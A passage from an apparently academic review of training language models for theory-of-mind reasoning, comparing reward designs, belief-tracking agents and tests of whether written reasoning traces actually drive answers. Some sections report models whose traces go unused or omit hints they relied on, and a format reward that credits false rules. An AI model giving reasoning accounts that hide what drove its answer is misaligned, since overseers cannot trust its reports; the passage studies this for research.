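The largest difference in accuracy comes from an experiment in which the reward barely depends on the steps. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) had models write a short rule before each answer, connecting what a person perceives, believes and does. In their example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte.

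They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 14B, on Hi-ToM, ToMi, BigToM and the simplest first- and second-order location questions in OpenToM. The comparison model writes free reasoning in place of the rule. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{answer}}, \qquad r_{\text{format}} = \pm 0.5, \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = \pm 2.$$

To earn the format points, a response needs one field for the rule and one for the answer, and the rule has to contain the word "if" followed by some text. The rule doesn't have to be true. For version 1 of the key story, the rule "If Ben watched Anna move the key, then he thinks she believes it is in the drawer" with the answer "drawer" earns the full 2.5 points, although Ben didn't watch her move it and the conclusion wouldn't follow if he had.

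The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing a trace, without rewarding correct steps in either. The table gives averages over the five model sizes, calculated from each model's results.

| Average accuracy (%) | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | OpenToM | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 32.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning on rules and answers | 31.3 | 60.6 | 84.0 | 69.6 | 61.4 |
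| GRPO with free reasoning | 35.3 | 71.4 | 87.2 | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| GRPO with rules | 47.0 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 |

With GRPO, models that wrote a rule scored on average 7.2 points higher than models that reasoned freely (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.4, from training repeated with three random seeds). The gain was more than 11 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, two datasets that failed Zhong and colleagues' audit, but averaged only about 2 on OpenToM, which passed. On OpenToM, rules raised the 3B model's score by 11.5 points and lowered the 0.5B model's by 7.4. Neither of the two smallest models got above 54% with rules, although fine-tuning on answers alone brought them to 65.6% and 69.0%.

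Fine-tuning on rules did worse than fine-tuning on answers alone, mostly because of lower scores on ToMi and OpenToM. This result partly fills a gap left by Zhong and colleagues, who did not fine-tune a model on written reasoning. GPT-5 mini wrote the reference rules without seeing the correct answers, so some may have been wrong or unhelpful. The training objective may also have contributed, because fine-tuning gives every token the same weight and a rule has many more tokens than an answer such as "drawer". Most of the training therefore goes into reproducing the rule's wording. Oh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. With GRPO, the model can keep whatever rules lead to right answers, even if their wording differs from GPT-5 mini's.

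Nobody checks the rules under GRPO, yet they raise accuracy on Hi-ToM by about 12 points over free reasoning, and their shorter length accounts for only about 2 of those points. Rules average 25 tokens, compared with 52 for free reasoning. Oh and colleagues tested the effect of length on Hi-ToM, where the difference in length was largest, by prompting the free-reasoning models to keep their traces about as short as the rules. Accuracy averaged over the five model sizes was 35.7% with ordinary free reasoning, 37.4% with short free reasoning and 47.2% with rules. The test was limited to one dataset with 180 test questions and one random seed. The advantage of rules over short reasoning was also much smaller for the 14B model, at 4.5 points, or eight questions.

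Another difference is that the rule-writing models had a warm-up. Before GRPO, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned them on a small set of examples until at least 95% of their responses had the required form. They report that rules still beat free reasoning without this warm-up, so it can't explain the whole gain. The form itself probably helps, because asking the models for a rule before the answer raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 52.4% even without any training. Writing an "if" clause about what someone saw or believes may lead a model to consider that person's point of view before answering, whether or not training rewards a correct clause.

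The authors point out that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is correct or whether the model uses it. Changing the format of the trace raised accuracy more in this study than the content reward did in Social-R1. When a step reward also introduces a new format, it is easy to mistake the format's effect for the reward's, so tests of process rewards need to control for format.

### How much could be chance?

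Oh and colleagues' results also show roughly how much training runs can differ. For the rule-writing models, the Hi-ToM score of the single run used for the length control differs from the three-run average by 1.9 to 2.8 points, depending on model size. That average includes the single run, so the gap between that run and the average of the other two is 1.5 times as large, or about 3 to 4 points. Differences that large between single runs therefore mean little on a test of this size.

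This matters for Social-R1 because Wu and colleagues report one result for each version of the reward and no measure of variation between training runs. An average over eight benchmarks should vary less between runs than a score on one. The four 8B models without the full reward have averages within 0.4 points of each other, which is some evidence that the full model's 72.70% was not just a lucky run. But the same four models range from 50.42% to 61.28% on ToMBench-Hard and from 62.33% to 70.67% on Hi-ToM, the two benchmarks that account for most of the gain, so their similar averages could be partly a coincidence.

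The 4B result is stronger because the gain is larger, appears on seven of the eight benchmarks, and shrinks most when the content reward is removed. This is some evidence that rewarding the content of the steps can raise a small model's accuracy a few points more than the outcome reward does. At 8B, the evidence supports a gain from the combined rewards, but not from rewarding correct steps in particular.

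## When the stated belief is right, does the right answer follow?

Rewarding correct belief-tracking steps raises accuracy only if the model then uses those steps to reach its answer. In one of the four sampled traces for the key story, the model correctly explained why Ben thinks Anna still believes the key is in the drawer, but then answered "box". If such mistakes are common, training may need to focus more on getting from the belief to the answer than on improving the beliefs.

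### Knowing what someone knows and predicting what they will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues built the SimpleToM dataset to measure this gap. It has questions about what a character knows, what she will do next, and whether her action was reasonable. For version 1 of the key story, one could ask whether Ben knows that the key has moved, where he will look for it, and whether looking in the drawer was reasonable. The last two answers follow from the first if you remember that Ben didn't see the move.

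In their experiments with Social-R1, Wu and colleagues scored the three kinds of question separately.

| Accuracy on SimpleToM (%) | What she knows | What she will do | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.68 | 52.57 | 69.57 |
| o3 | 98.95 | 80.30 | 49.96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.08 | 73.50 | 49.08 |
| GPT-5, prompted to reason step by step | 98.34 | 69.49 | 45.51 |
| GPT-5 with a mental-state aid | 99.74 | 99.13 | 98.87 |
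| Qwen3 4B before training | 90.32 | 49.87 | 22.14 |
| Qwen3 4B, outcome reward only | 92.68 | 85.35 | 90.85 |
| Qwen3 4B, full reward | 86.49 | 92.07 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 94.42 | 57.11 | 33.74 |
| Qwen3 8B, outcome reward only | 97.91 | 86.49 | 98.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, full reward | 98.78 | 91.98 | 99.48 |

The versions of o3 and GPT-5 date from April and August 2025, so newer models may do better. GPT-5's scores imply that in at least 49% of the stories it was right about what the character knew but wrong about whether her action was reasonable. Its accuracy on that yes-or-no question, also 49%, is no better than guessing, and the untrained 4B model's 22% is far worse. A model can score that low only by repeating the same mistake. It probably judges the action by the facts of the story instead of by what the character knew. For example, it would judge looking in the drawer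 unreasonable because the key is in the bag.

Prompting GPT-5 to reason step by step made its predictions and judgements slightly worse, but a mental-state aid raised its overall accuracy from 73.55% to 99.24% and o3's from 76.40% to 96.72%. Wu and colleagues label the aid "MS", for mental states. Presumably it shows the model the character's mental state before the model answers. This could be the correct mental state or the model's own answer to the knowledge question. Which one it is makes little difference for GPT-5, since it answered that question correctly 98% of the time.

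GPT-5 could therefore draw the right conclusion once the belief was stated, but often didn't use the belief unprompted. This supports rewarding belief-tracking steps, because the reward could train a model to write down the belief before making a prediction. The if-then rules that Oh and colleagues had their models write are another attempt to solve this problem. But the aid didn't work equally well for every model. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on what the character will do from 52.57% to 83.26%, while its accuracy on whether the action was reasonable fell from 69.57% to 40.10%.

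Using the outcome reward alone also closed most of the gap. The 4B model gained 35 points on predictions and 69 on judgements, but only 2 on questions about what the character knows. Wu and colleagues did not train it on SimpleToM questions. They used most of the 800 ToMBench-Hard items for training, and 111 of the 800 ask for a prediction of someone's actions. The model could already infer most of the beliefs, and rewarding its answers seems to have taught it to use them.

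The full reward raised prediction scores by another 7 points for the 4B model and 5 for the 8B model. Removing only the content reward, which scores whether the steps are right, lowered them by 15 and 8 points. These drops overstate what the content reward adds to an outcome reward, because without it both models did worse than with the outcome reward alone. Part of the content reward's effect was to offset harm from the structure and length rewards.

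The 4B model's other scores are harder to interpret. After training with the full reward, it judged every action correctly, but it was right about what the character knew less often than before training. In at least 13.5% of the stories, it judged the action correctly while being wrong about the knowledge that the judgment should depend on. It may have learned to call almost any action reasonable, which would earn a high score if "reasonable" is usually the correct answer. A high score on the last question therefore doesn't show that the model used the character's beliefs to answer it.

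### Wrong choices after correct reasoning

SimpleToM tests the belief and the action in separate questions, so a model that gets the action question wrong may never have written the belief in that trace. Zhong and colleagues looked for the mistake within a single response. Three PhD students independently classified the errors on OpenToM and ToMATO made by the model trained with reinforcement learning and a trace, and the analysis kept only labels that at least two of them agreed on. In about 15% of the errors, the reasoning was correct but the model chose the wrong option.

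The trained 7B model answered about one question in ten incorrectly on each dataset. If 15% of those errors on both datasets followed correct reasoning, then about 1.5% of all its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong final choice. Preventing these errors would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. In about half of all errors, the model lost track of the relevant person or object, and preventing those would raise accuracy by about 5 points. Improving this model's reasoning steps would therefore help more than making its answers follow from them more reliably.

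These estimates are rough, since Zhong and colleagues don't say how many errors the students examined. They also come from an already trained model. An outcome reward penalises a response with a wrong answer even if its reasoning is good, so such responses may have been more common at the start of training.

### Rewarding the action instead of the belief

An agent that acts over several turns can also go against its stated belief by answering before it has enough evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB) to train agents that search for hidden objects or other hidden answers. At each turn, the agent reasons, writes down the answers it still considers possible, and then either looks for more evidence or gives its final answer.

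In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 remain, each with probability one half. The simulator knows the rules of the game and can compute these probabilities exactly. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that fit everything the agent has seen before turn $t$, and let $p_0$ give each answer's probability at the start. The probability of an answer $\theta$ in $S_t$ is then

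$$b_t(\theta) = \frac{p_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in S_t} p_0(\theta')},$$

and every other answer has probability 0. This is the exact posterior, the belief that the evidence supports. The formula is this simple because in these games an action always has the same result for a given hidden answer.

A teacher program uses the posterior to compare the value of answering now with the value of looking further. The reward for an action $u$ is $\log \pi^*(u \mid b_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the probability that the teacher would take that action. In a variant, Sin and colleagues also rewarded the belief line for agreeing with the posterior. The table shows both rewards for four possible turns, along with the share of claims in the belief line that are true according to a judge who knows where the cylinder is.

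| Stated as possible | Action | Reward for the action | Reward for the belief | Judge who knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 1/2 |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −2.64 | 1/4 |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −0.07 | 1/2 |
| Cup 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −9.92 | 1 or 0 |

In the third turn, the agent's belief is correct, but it doesn't act on it. On this logarithmic scale, a gap of 7.42 means the teacher is about 1,700 times as likely to lift cup 2 as to answer "cup 4". The agent gets the low score even if the cylinder is under cup 4, whereas an outcome reward would give full credit for the lucky guess. The judge would also give a lucky "cup 4" twice the score of the accurate statement that two cups remain.

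The main version of RLVB rewards only the action, so what the agent writes in the belief line does not count toward the reward. Training still affects that line because it makes the whole turn more or less likely. Like GRPO, RLVB compares sampled responses with each other, but here all the responses in a group continue from the same point in the same game. Each decision is therefore compared only with others based on the same evidence.

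Sin and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that take both images and text. They tested them on unseen games of the seven training tasks (HiddenGames), on puzzles in which the agent sees a large picture through a small window (Pro-Worlds), and on tasks in simulated kitchens (RoboQuest). Their training raised average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and benchmark from 25.6% to 42.7%, while GRPO with an outcome reward lowered it by one point.

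Training mainly changed when the agents answered. Sin and colleagues counted the turns at which the evidence was insufficient and the agent's belief line still named several answers. Untrained models that wrote a belief line gave a final answer at 3 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the task. After training, the range was 0.1 to 2.2%. The belief lines didn't become consistently more accurate. On Pro-Worlds, for example, all three models' lines matched the evidence less often after training.

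Agents would also give fewer premature answers if training had only made them slower to answer. The trained agents did search longer, and they ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained models. But on the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, they answered on about 79% of the turns when their written line named a single answer, so they weren't simply waiting. The line and the action could still both come from the same internal estimate. To show that the action depends on the written line, a test would have to change the line, as those in the next section do.

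### What happened when the belief was rewarded too

To separate the two rewards, Sin and colleagues trained one of the 4B models on a smaller set of samples with different combinations.

| Accuracy (%) | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a belief line | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action rewarded | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and belief rewarded | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
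| Belief rewarded | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Adding the belief reward made the belief lines much more accurate. They listed exactly the answers still possible on 57% of HiddenGames turns, up from 39%, and on 82% of Pro-Worlds turns, up from 60%. But answer accuracy hardly changed on HiddenGames and fell by 10 points on RoboQuest. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points across three training runs with another model and slightly different settings, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the drop on RoboQuest probably isn't.

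One reason may be that the agent learned to rely too heavily on its stated belief. With both rewards, when its stated belief on HiddenGames named a single answer, it gave a final answer 98% of the time if the evidence left only one possibility and 95% of the time if it left several. With only the action rewarded, the rates were 83% and 44%. Part of this contrast may come from differences between the tasks, because on the tabletop tasks alone, with the results of the three trained models pooled, the two rates were almost identical (78.6% and 78.5%). The contrast therefore does not by itself show that the action reward taught the agent to notice when its stated belief was wrong.

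The last row of the table is weaker evidence against belief rewards than it looks. In that run, the reward did not depend on the action or the final answer, so the agent had no incentive to learn when to answer. Sin and colleagues also switched off a rule that withholds credit from turns whose action the teacher rejects. Social-R1, by contrast, always combines its step rewards with a reward for the answer.

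A comparison method in the same study used Proximal Policy Optimization with both an outcome reward for the episode and a language-model judge that scored the stated beliefs at every turn. On average, it was 7.9 points more accurate than the untrained models and about 4 points more accurate than untrained models that also wrote a belief line. With the outcome reward alone and no belief line, the same algorithm lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Rewarding stated beliefs therefore probably helped here, despite the judge's bias towards lucky guesses, but RLVB did better in eight of the nine settings.

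Agents that make better use of their beliefs are also more likely to answer wrongly when those beliefs are wrong. The share of episodes in which agents had sufficient evidence but answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%, mostly because they misread what they had seen and based their answers on that misreading.

### Checking stated beliefs against later observations

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, took the opposite approach with a method called ReBel. At each step, their agent writes a structured belief about its surroundings, then a short thought, then an action. If it believes that a key is in a box and opens the box to find it empty, the next observation contradicts the belief. The belief reward at step $t$ is the share of checkable statements that the next observation supports,

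$$r_t = \frac{\sum_k m_{t,k}\,C_{t,k}}{\sum_k m_{t,k}},$$

where $m_{t,k}$ is 1 if the observation can settle statement $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{t,k}$ is 1 if the observation agrees with what the agent believed. If three statements can be checked and two hold, the reward is 2/3. A statement that nothing has yet confirmed or refuted waits in a buffer. When evidence arrives, the credit goes back to the step at which the agent made the statement. This needs neither a judge nor step labels, because the environment itself shows whether the belief was right.

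ReBel also uses the stated beliefs to compare actions. It groups steps from different attempts at a task in which the agent wrote the same belief, and gives credit to those that led to better results than the rest of the group. Tang and colleagues added ReBel's parts one at a time to a 1.5B model trained on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and found that this grouping helped more than the reward for accurate beliefs.

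| Training method | Success on ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9 |
| With a written belief | 78.1 |
| With actions also compared within groups that share a belief | 93.0 |
| With the belief reward as well | 96.9 |

The test has 128 tasks, so the last gain of 3.9 points is five more tasks completed. In the main experiment, the full method averaged 93.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. That average is almost the same as the score without the belief reward, so the ablation doesn't show that rewarding accurate beliefs helped. Nearly all of the improvement came from having the model write down its belief and use it to compare actions. The full method also raised success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 56.8% with GRPO to 75.1%, but that comparison doesn't show how much each part contributed.

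### From surroundings to other minds

Both RLVB and ReBel concern an agent's beliefs about its surroundings, rather than about what someone else believes. They work partly because of features that false-belief stories lack.

When the untrained agents in Sin and colleagues' experiments named a single possibility in their line and then answered, their answer matched it at least 96% of the time. They failed to wait while several possibilities remained. GPT-5's failure on SimpleToM is different, because it predicts the wrong action even though the story already contains everything it needs. Training a model when to answer would do little to fix that, since waiting would bring no new evidence.

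The advantage of scoring an action against the exact posterior also disappears when only one answer is possible. In version 1 of the key story, the rules determine what Ben believes and, if his goal is also fixed, where he will look. A reward based on the posterior would then give "drawer" the highest score and everything else a low score, as an outcome reward already does. The two rewards differ only when the story leaves a person's beliefs or goals uncertain.

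A search agent should act on its own belief about where the object is, but a model predicting what Ben will do should use Ben's belief about the key. For the lesson from search agents to carry over, training would have to strengthen the link between Ben's belief and his action without also encouraging the model to answer from its own knowledge.

ReBel's check also requires that something later reveal whether the stated belief was right. An agent can open a box to check what's inside, but it can check what Ben believes only by asking him or watching what he does. As with labels based on behaviour, he may never do anything that reveals his belief.

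RLVB would carry over most directly to a task in which the model watches someone and decides when it has seen enough to name their goal. Suppose again that Ben walks towards a box that holds both the key and a pair of scissors. If a planning program controls him, as in MindZero's grid world, a simulator could compute the probability of each goal after every move. It could then reward the model for continuing to watch while both goals remain plausible, and for naming one once his actions show which he is pursuing.

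## Do the written steps produce the answer?

A correct written belief followed by a correct answer doesn't show that the written steps produced the answer, because the model may have worked out each separately from the story. To test whether the steps affect the answer, an experimenter has to change them, or the model's internal states, and see whether the answer changes too.

### Editing a step in the key story

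Suppose a model starts its trace for version 1 of the key story with "Ben left before Anna moved the key." We replace that sentence with "Ben was still in the room when Anna moved the key to the box", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the answer depends on this step, the model should conclude that Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is in the box and answer "box".

Only some edits are informative.

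| False step put into the trace | Answer if the model follows it | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was still in the room when Anna moved the key to the box | box | Whether the answer depends on who saw what |
| Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is in the box | box | Little, because the step already contains an answer to copy |
| Anna thinks the key is in the drawer | drawer | Nothing, because the answer is "drawer" without the edit too |
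| Clara thinks the key is in the box | drawer | Whether the model copies any location in the trace |

The edit about Clara is a control. Her belief doesn't affect the correct answer, so a model that switches to "box" after reading the edit is picking up locations regardless of whose belief they belong to.

If the model answers "drawer" after the edit about Ben, the result is harder to interpret, because the story is still in the prompt and contradicts the edited step. A model that normally depends on its steps might reject one that contradicts the story. A story that doesn't establish whether Ben saw Anna move the key would avoid this problem. For example, Ben could leave the room but stand outside by the window. If the model's answer depends on its trace, it should then be "box" after a step in which he saw her and "drawer" after one in which he didn't.

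### Edit tests on other kinds of questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran edit tests on three general benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions, and the harder reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They took 7,691 questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step early, midway or late in the trace, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If they had asked for the answer in a separate turn, the model could have worked it out afresh from the question.

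The edits led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. The model's ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it followed its trace more closely on harder questions. Part of this pattern may arise because any interruption may lead a model to a wrong answer on a hard question. But words from the false step reappeared more often in the continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which suggests that the model was using the step.

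In Jia and Mu's statistical analysis, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for only 0.8%. But the kind of edit seems to make a large difference in at least one task. On BBH's arithmetic problems, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while verbal edits, such as a confident false claim, did so at most about 24% of the time. An edit test on belief-tracking steps should therefore use several kinds of edit.

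It also helps to know why a model recovers from a false step. If it writes that the step must be wrong, it has at least taken the step into account, whereas a model that recovers silently, carrying on as if nothing had happened, may never have used it. This distinction is difficult to measure. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations, and the share of recoveries it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions. The count of wrong answers didn't depend on that wording.

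They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for long reasoning, and found that false steps misled it less often. They credit reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning on traces from a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. If training on theory of mind also teaches a model to check its steps against the story, the model will follow fewer false steps. An edit test could then make the trained model look less dependent on its trace than it is.

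Other tests put a hint in the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace. Jia and Mu summarise 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed relying on such a hint less than 20% of the time. Omitting something that influenced the answer is a different failure from writing steps that go unused. A model that answers Hi-ToM questions by looking up who left first, but writes only about beliefs, would fail in both ways.

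*Jev-ToM* (2026) describes materials for a related intervention in theory of mind. A language model writes a short explanation for every answer option of a question. The explanation for the correct option has to follow from the story, and each of the others has to support its own option through a plausible mistake, such as a wrong claim about what someone saw. The materials also include a neutral passage that supports no option, which can be used to check whether extra text alone changes the answer. Explanations like these test how easily a model's answer changes when it is given reasons it didn't write. Testing whether a model depends on its own steps would require editing a trace it produced itself.

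### Cutting the trace short or leaving it out

Another test is to stop the trace early and have the model answer. If the answer after the first step matches the answer after the full trace, the later steps were probably unnecessary. This test can mislead on belief questions, because the first step often names the right location. In version 1, a trace might open with "Ben last saw the key in the drawer." A model stopped there could answer "drawer" because it is the only location in the trace so far.

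The most drastic test removes the whole reasoning trace. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a thinking phase on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Qwen3 is especially useful for this comparison because the same weights can run in both modes.

| Accuracy (%) | 8B, no thinking | 8B, thinking | 32B, no thinking | 32B, thinking |
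|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Thinking changed the outcome more often than these averages suggest. On Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the 32B model answered 58 correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. Thinking therefore changed whether the answer was right on 88 questions, and on almost half of those it made the answer wrong.

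Gong and colleagues also cut off the model's thinking at a fixed length and made it answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, the 8B model scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, about 15 points more than without thinking and 22 more than with its ordinary thinking, so the text written before the cutoff seems to have helped a lot. They conclude that long thinking itself harms performance on theory of mind, noting that OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

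A limit on output length may explain much of this. Gong and colleagues allowed most models no more than 2,048 tokens, and a response that reaches the limit while the model is still thinking contains no answer. In English, 2,048 tokens is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM were concentrated. Many of these errors may be unfinished responses, and stopping the thinking earlier would fix them by leaving room for an answer. The limit may also have contributed to DeepSeek-R1 and the 8B model doing much better on Hi-ToM without the answer options. Gong and colleagues think the models were matching options instead of deducing the answer, but going through 15 options also uses up tokens.

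In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a version of Claude that reasons before answering did significantly better on altered versions of familiar tasks than a version that doesn't. Results like this show that reasoning first can change a model's answers, but not which statements in the reasoning are responsible.

Zhong and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without a trace, but they trained a separate model for each condition. The model trained without a trace had learned to do without one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other model needed its trace. A closer test would make the model trained with a trace answer immediately. A large drop in accuracy would be ambiguous, because it might occur simply because training had never prepared the model to answer this way. If accuracy hardly changed, that would be strong evidence that the model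 didn't need the trace.

### Giving the trace to another model

The experiments on models trained in theory of mind mostly test whether a trace helps a different model answer. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the traces their trained models had written for 600 fourth-order questions. They then repeated the test without each trace's last sentence, which often contains the answer. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answer from their 7B model's traces and gave the rest to the same model as it was before training.

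| Trace written by | Reader | Reader alone (%) | With full trace | With conclusion or answer removed | Writer's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' 7B-1M | GPT-4o-mini | 30.50 | 91.83 | 77.33 | 94.50 |
| Lu and colleagues' 3B | GPT-4o-mini | 30.50 | 76.17 | 55.83 | 88.17 |
| Zhong and colleagues' 7B, OpenToM | Untrained 7B | 46.4 | – | 74.7 | 89.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues' 7B, ToMATO | Untrained 7B | 67.5 | – | 82.0 | 90.0 |

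The traces contain useful information. Even the 3B model's shortened traces, with their last sentence removed, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 25 points. Some of this gain may come from answers that appear earlier in the trace. For example, deleting the last sentence of "Ben last saw the key in the drawer. Anna moved it after he had left. So he thinks she thinks it is in the drawer" leaves only the correct location, the drawer.

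However, a trace can help a reader even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. A model could write an accurate account of who saw what and still get its answer from a shortcut. A trace that does reflect how the model reached its answer can also mislead a reader if it contains a false step.

With the full trace, GPT-4o-mini was 12 points less accurate than the 3B model that had written it, so on at least 12% of the questions the 3B model was right and GPT-4o-mini was wrong. For the 7B-1M model, that minimum is under 3%. The 3B model may have reached some of its answers in a way that it didn't write down, which would fit the collapse of its traces during training. But GPT-4o-mini may also have misread a correct trace or relied on its own reasoning instead.

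Looking at the writer's mistakes would be more revealing. If a reader given the trace without its conclusion tends to make the same mistake as the writer, the error probably comes from the trace. If the reader answers correctly where the writer didn't, the writer must have departed from its own steps or drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Lu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues report the readers' accuracy but not how often writer and reader gave the same answer.

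A reader may also benefit from a trace without using anything in it about beliefs. A list of who left when would already save GPT-4o-mini much of the work in a Hi-ToM story. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to separate difficulty in following events from difficulty in reasoning about beliefs. A planning language describes the story's events formally, a program checks the resulting sequence of states, and the model answers using this verified record. If most errors disappear, the difficulty lay in following the events. Any remaining errors are better evidence that the model has trouble with beliefs. The same idea could be applied to the traces of trained models by giving a reader only the sentences about events, and then only those about beliefs.

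Oh and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the if-then rules that their trained models had written. Rules from models with at least 3B parameters generally improved its answers, except for the 3B model's rules for Hi-ToM. Rules from the 0.5B and 1.5B models made its answers worse, even though these two models did better on Hi-ToM, ToMi and BigToM when they wrote rules than when they reasoned freely.

Two examples show why such rules don't help a reader. In a ToMi story, Noah sees a sweater in a bucket and leaves before Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The 0.5B model wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and then correctly answered that he will look in the bucket. In a BigToM story, the model wrote a rule that inferred Tanya's opinion of some computer code from her noticing donuts, and it again answered correctly.

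The model may have found these answers without using the rules. But even a nonsensical rule can affect the answer, since writing "bucket" makes the model more likely to repeat the word. Editing the rule would distinguish these explanations. If we change it to "he will enter the pantry" and the model answers "pantry", the rule influenced the answer, though hardly as reasoning about Noah.

Larger models made such mistakes too. In a Hi-ToM story, Jackson leaves the cellar before Charlotte moves some corn, and the question asks where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is. The 14B model's rule included the condition that Benjamin never entered the cellar, although he came in with everyone else. If Benjamin had never been there, Jackson would have had no reason to think he had any belief about the corn. The model still answered correctly, so it probably didn't use that condition to reach its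 answer. Oh and colleagues chose examples in which every model shown was right, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common the problem is.

### Judges, attention maps and altered stories

A language-model judge can compare a trace with the story, but it can't determine how the model arrived at its answer. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges. After training, the judges' average "faithfulness" rating rose from 2.2 to 9.4 out of 10 on OpenToM and from 4.1 to 9.5 on ToMATO. These ratings only measure whether a trace contains anything made up, so they don't show that the answer depends on the trace.

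Attention maps show only part of what happens inside a model. Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one, and the attention weights show how strongly it draws on each. Zhong and colleagues plotted the last layer's weights, averaged over all its attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel). In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and Grant moves the banana away. As the trained model wrote its trace and its answer about Matthew's attitude, its attention was concentrated on the sentences about his wish and the move. The attention of the untrained and fine-tuned models was more scattered or went to irrelevant parts of the story.

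In a larger test, three PhD students marked the sentences that determine the answer in 100 examples. In 89% of them, the three sentences the trained model attended to most included all the marked ones. Zhong and colleagues don't report this figure for the other models, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to training.

More importantly, their maps show attention to the story's sentences but leave out attention to the trace. If the model attends to the story's key sentences while it produces the answer, it may be bypassing the trace and getting the answer directly from them. Heavy attention also doesn't prove influence on the answer. A causal test would block the answer's attention to the trace and check whether the answer changes.

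Zhong and colleagues' causal test changes a small detail in a story to reverse the correct answer. Because the test changes the story and not the trace, a model that ignores the trace it writes can pass by reading the new story correctly. The model fine-tuned on answers alone wrote no trace, and it still often answered both versions of an OpenToM story correctly. The trace-writing model did so more often, but testing whether its steps were the reason would require changing the story while keeping the old trace, or changing the trace while keeping the old story. In the first case, a model that followed the old trace would give the old answer.

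Even as a test of sensitivity to the story, accuracy after the change can mislead on its own. The drop in accuracy is informative only for a model that did well on the original stories. The untrained model scored 45% on the original OpenToM stories and 46% on the altered ones, but with scores this low, it may not have answered both versions of any story correctly.

### Tracking beliefs without writing them down

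Language models can keep track of at least some beliefs internally. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied three models that had to answer immediately, without writing a reasoning trace. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model might be asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and it is told to answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing.

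A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a vector for every token, which is a long list of numbers. Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks whether each person, container and drink comes first or second in the story. It then finds the answer in two steps, which they call lookbacks.

- At the word "coffee", the model stores the markers for Carla and the cup, together with the marker for "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their markers to find this entry and retrieves "second drink".
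- It then uses "second drink" to go back to the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from interchange interventions, in which experimenters run the model on two stories, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the other, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The experimenters copied the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, from the tea story into the coffee story.

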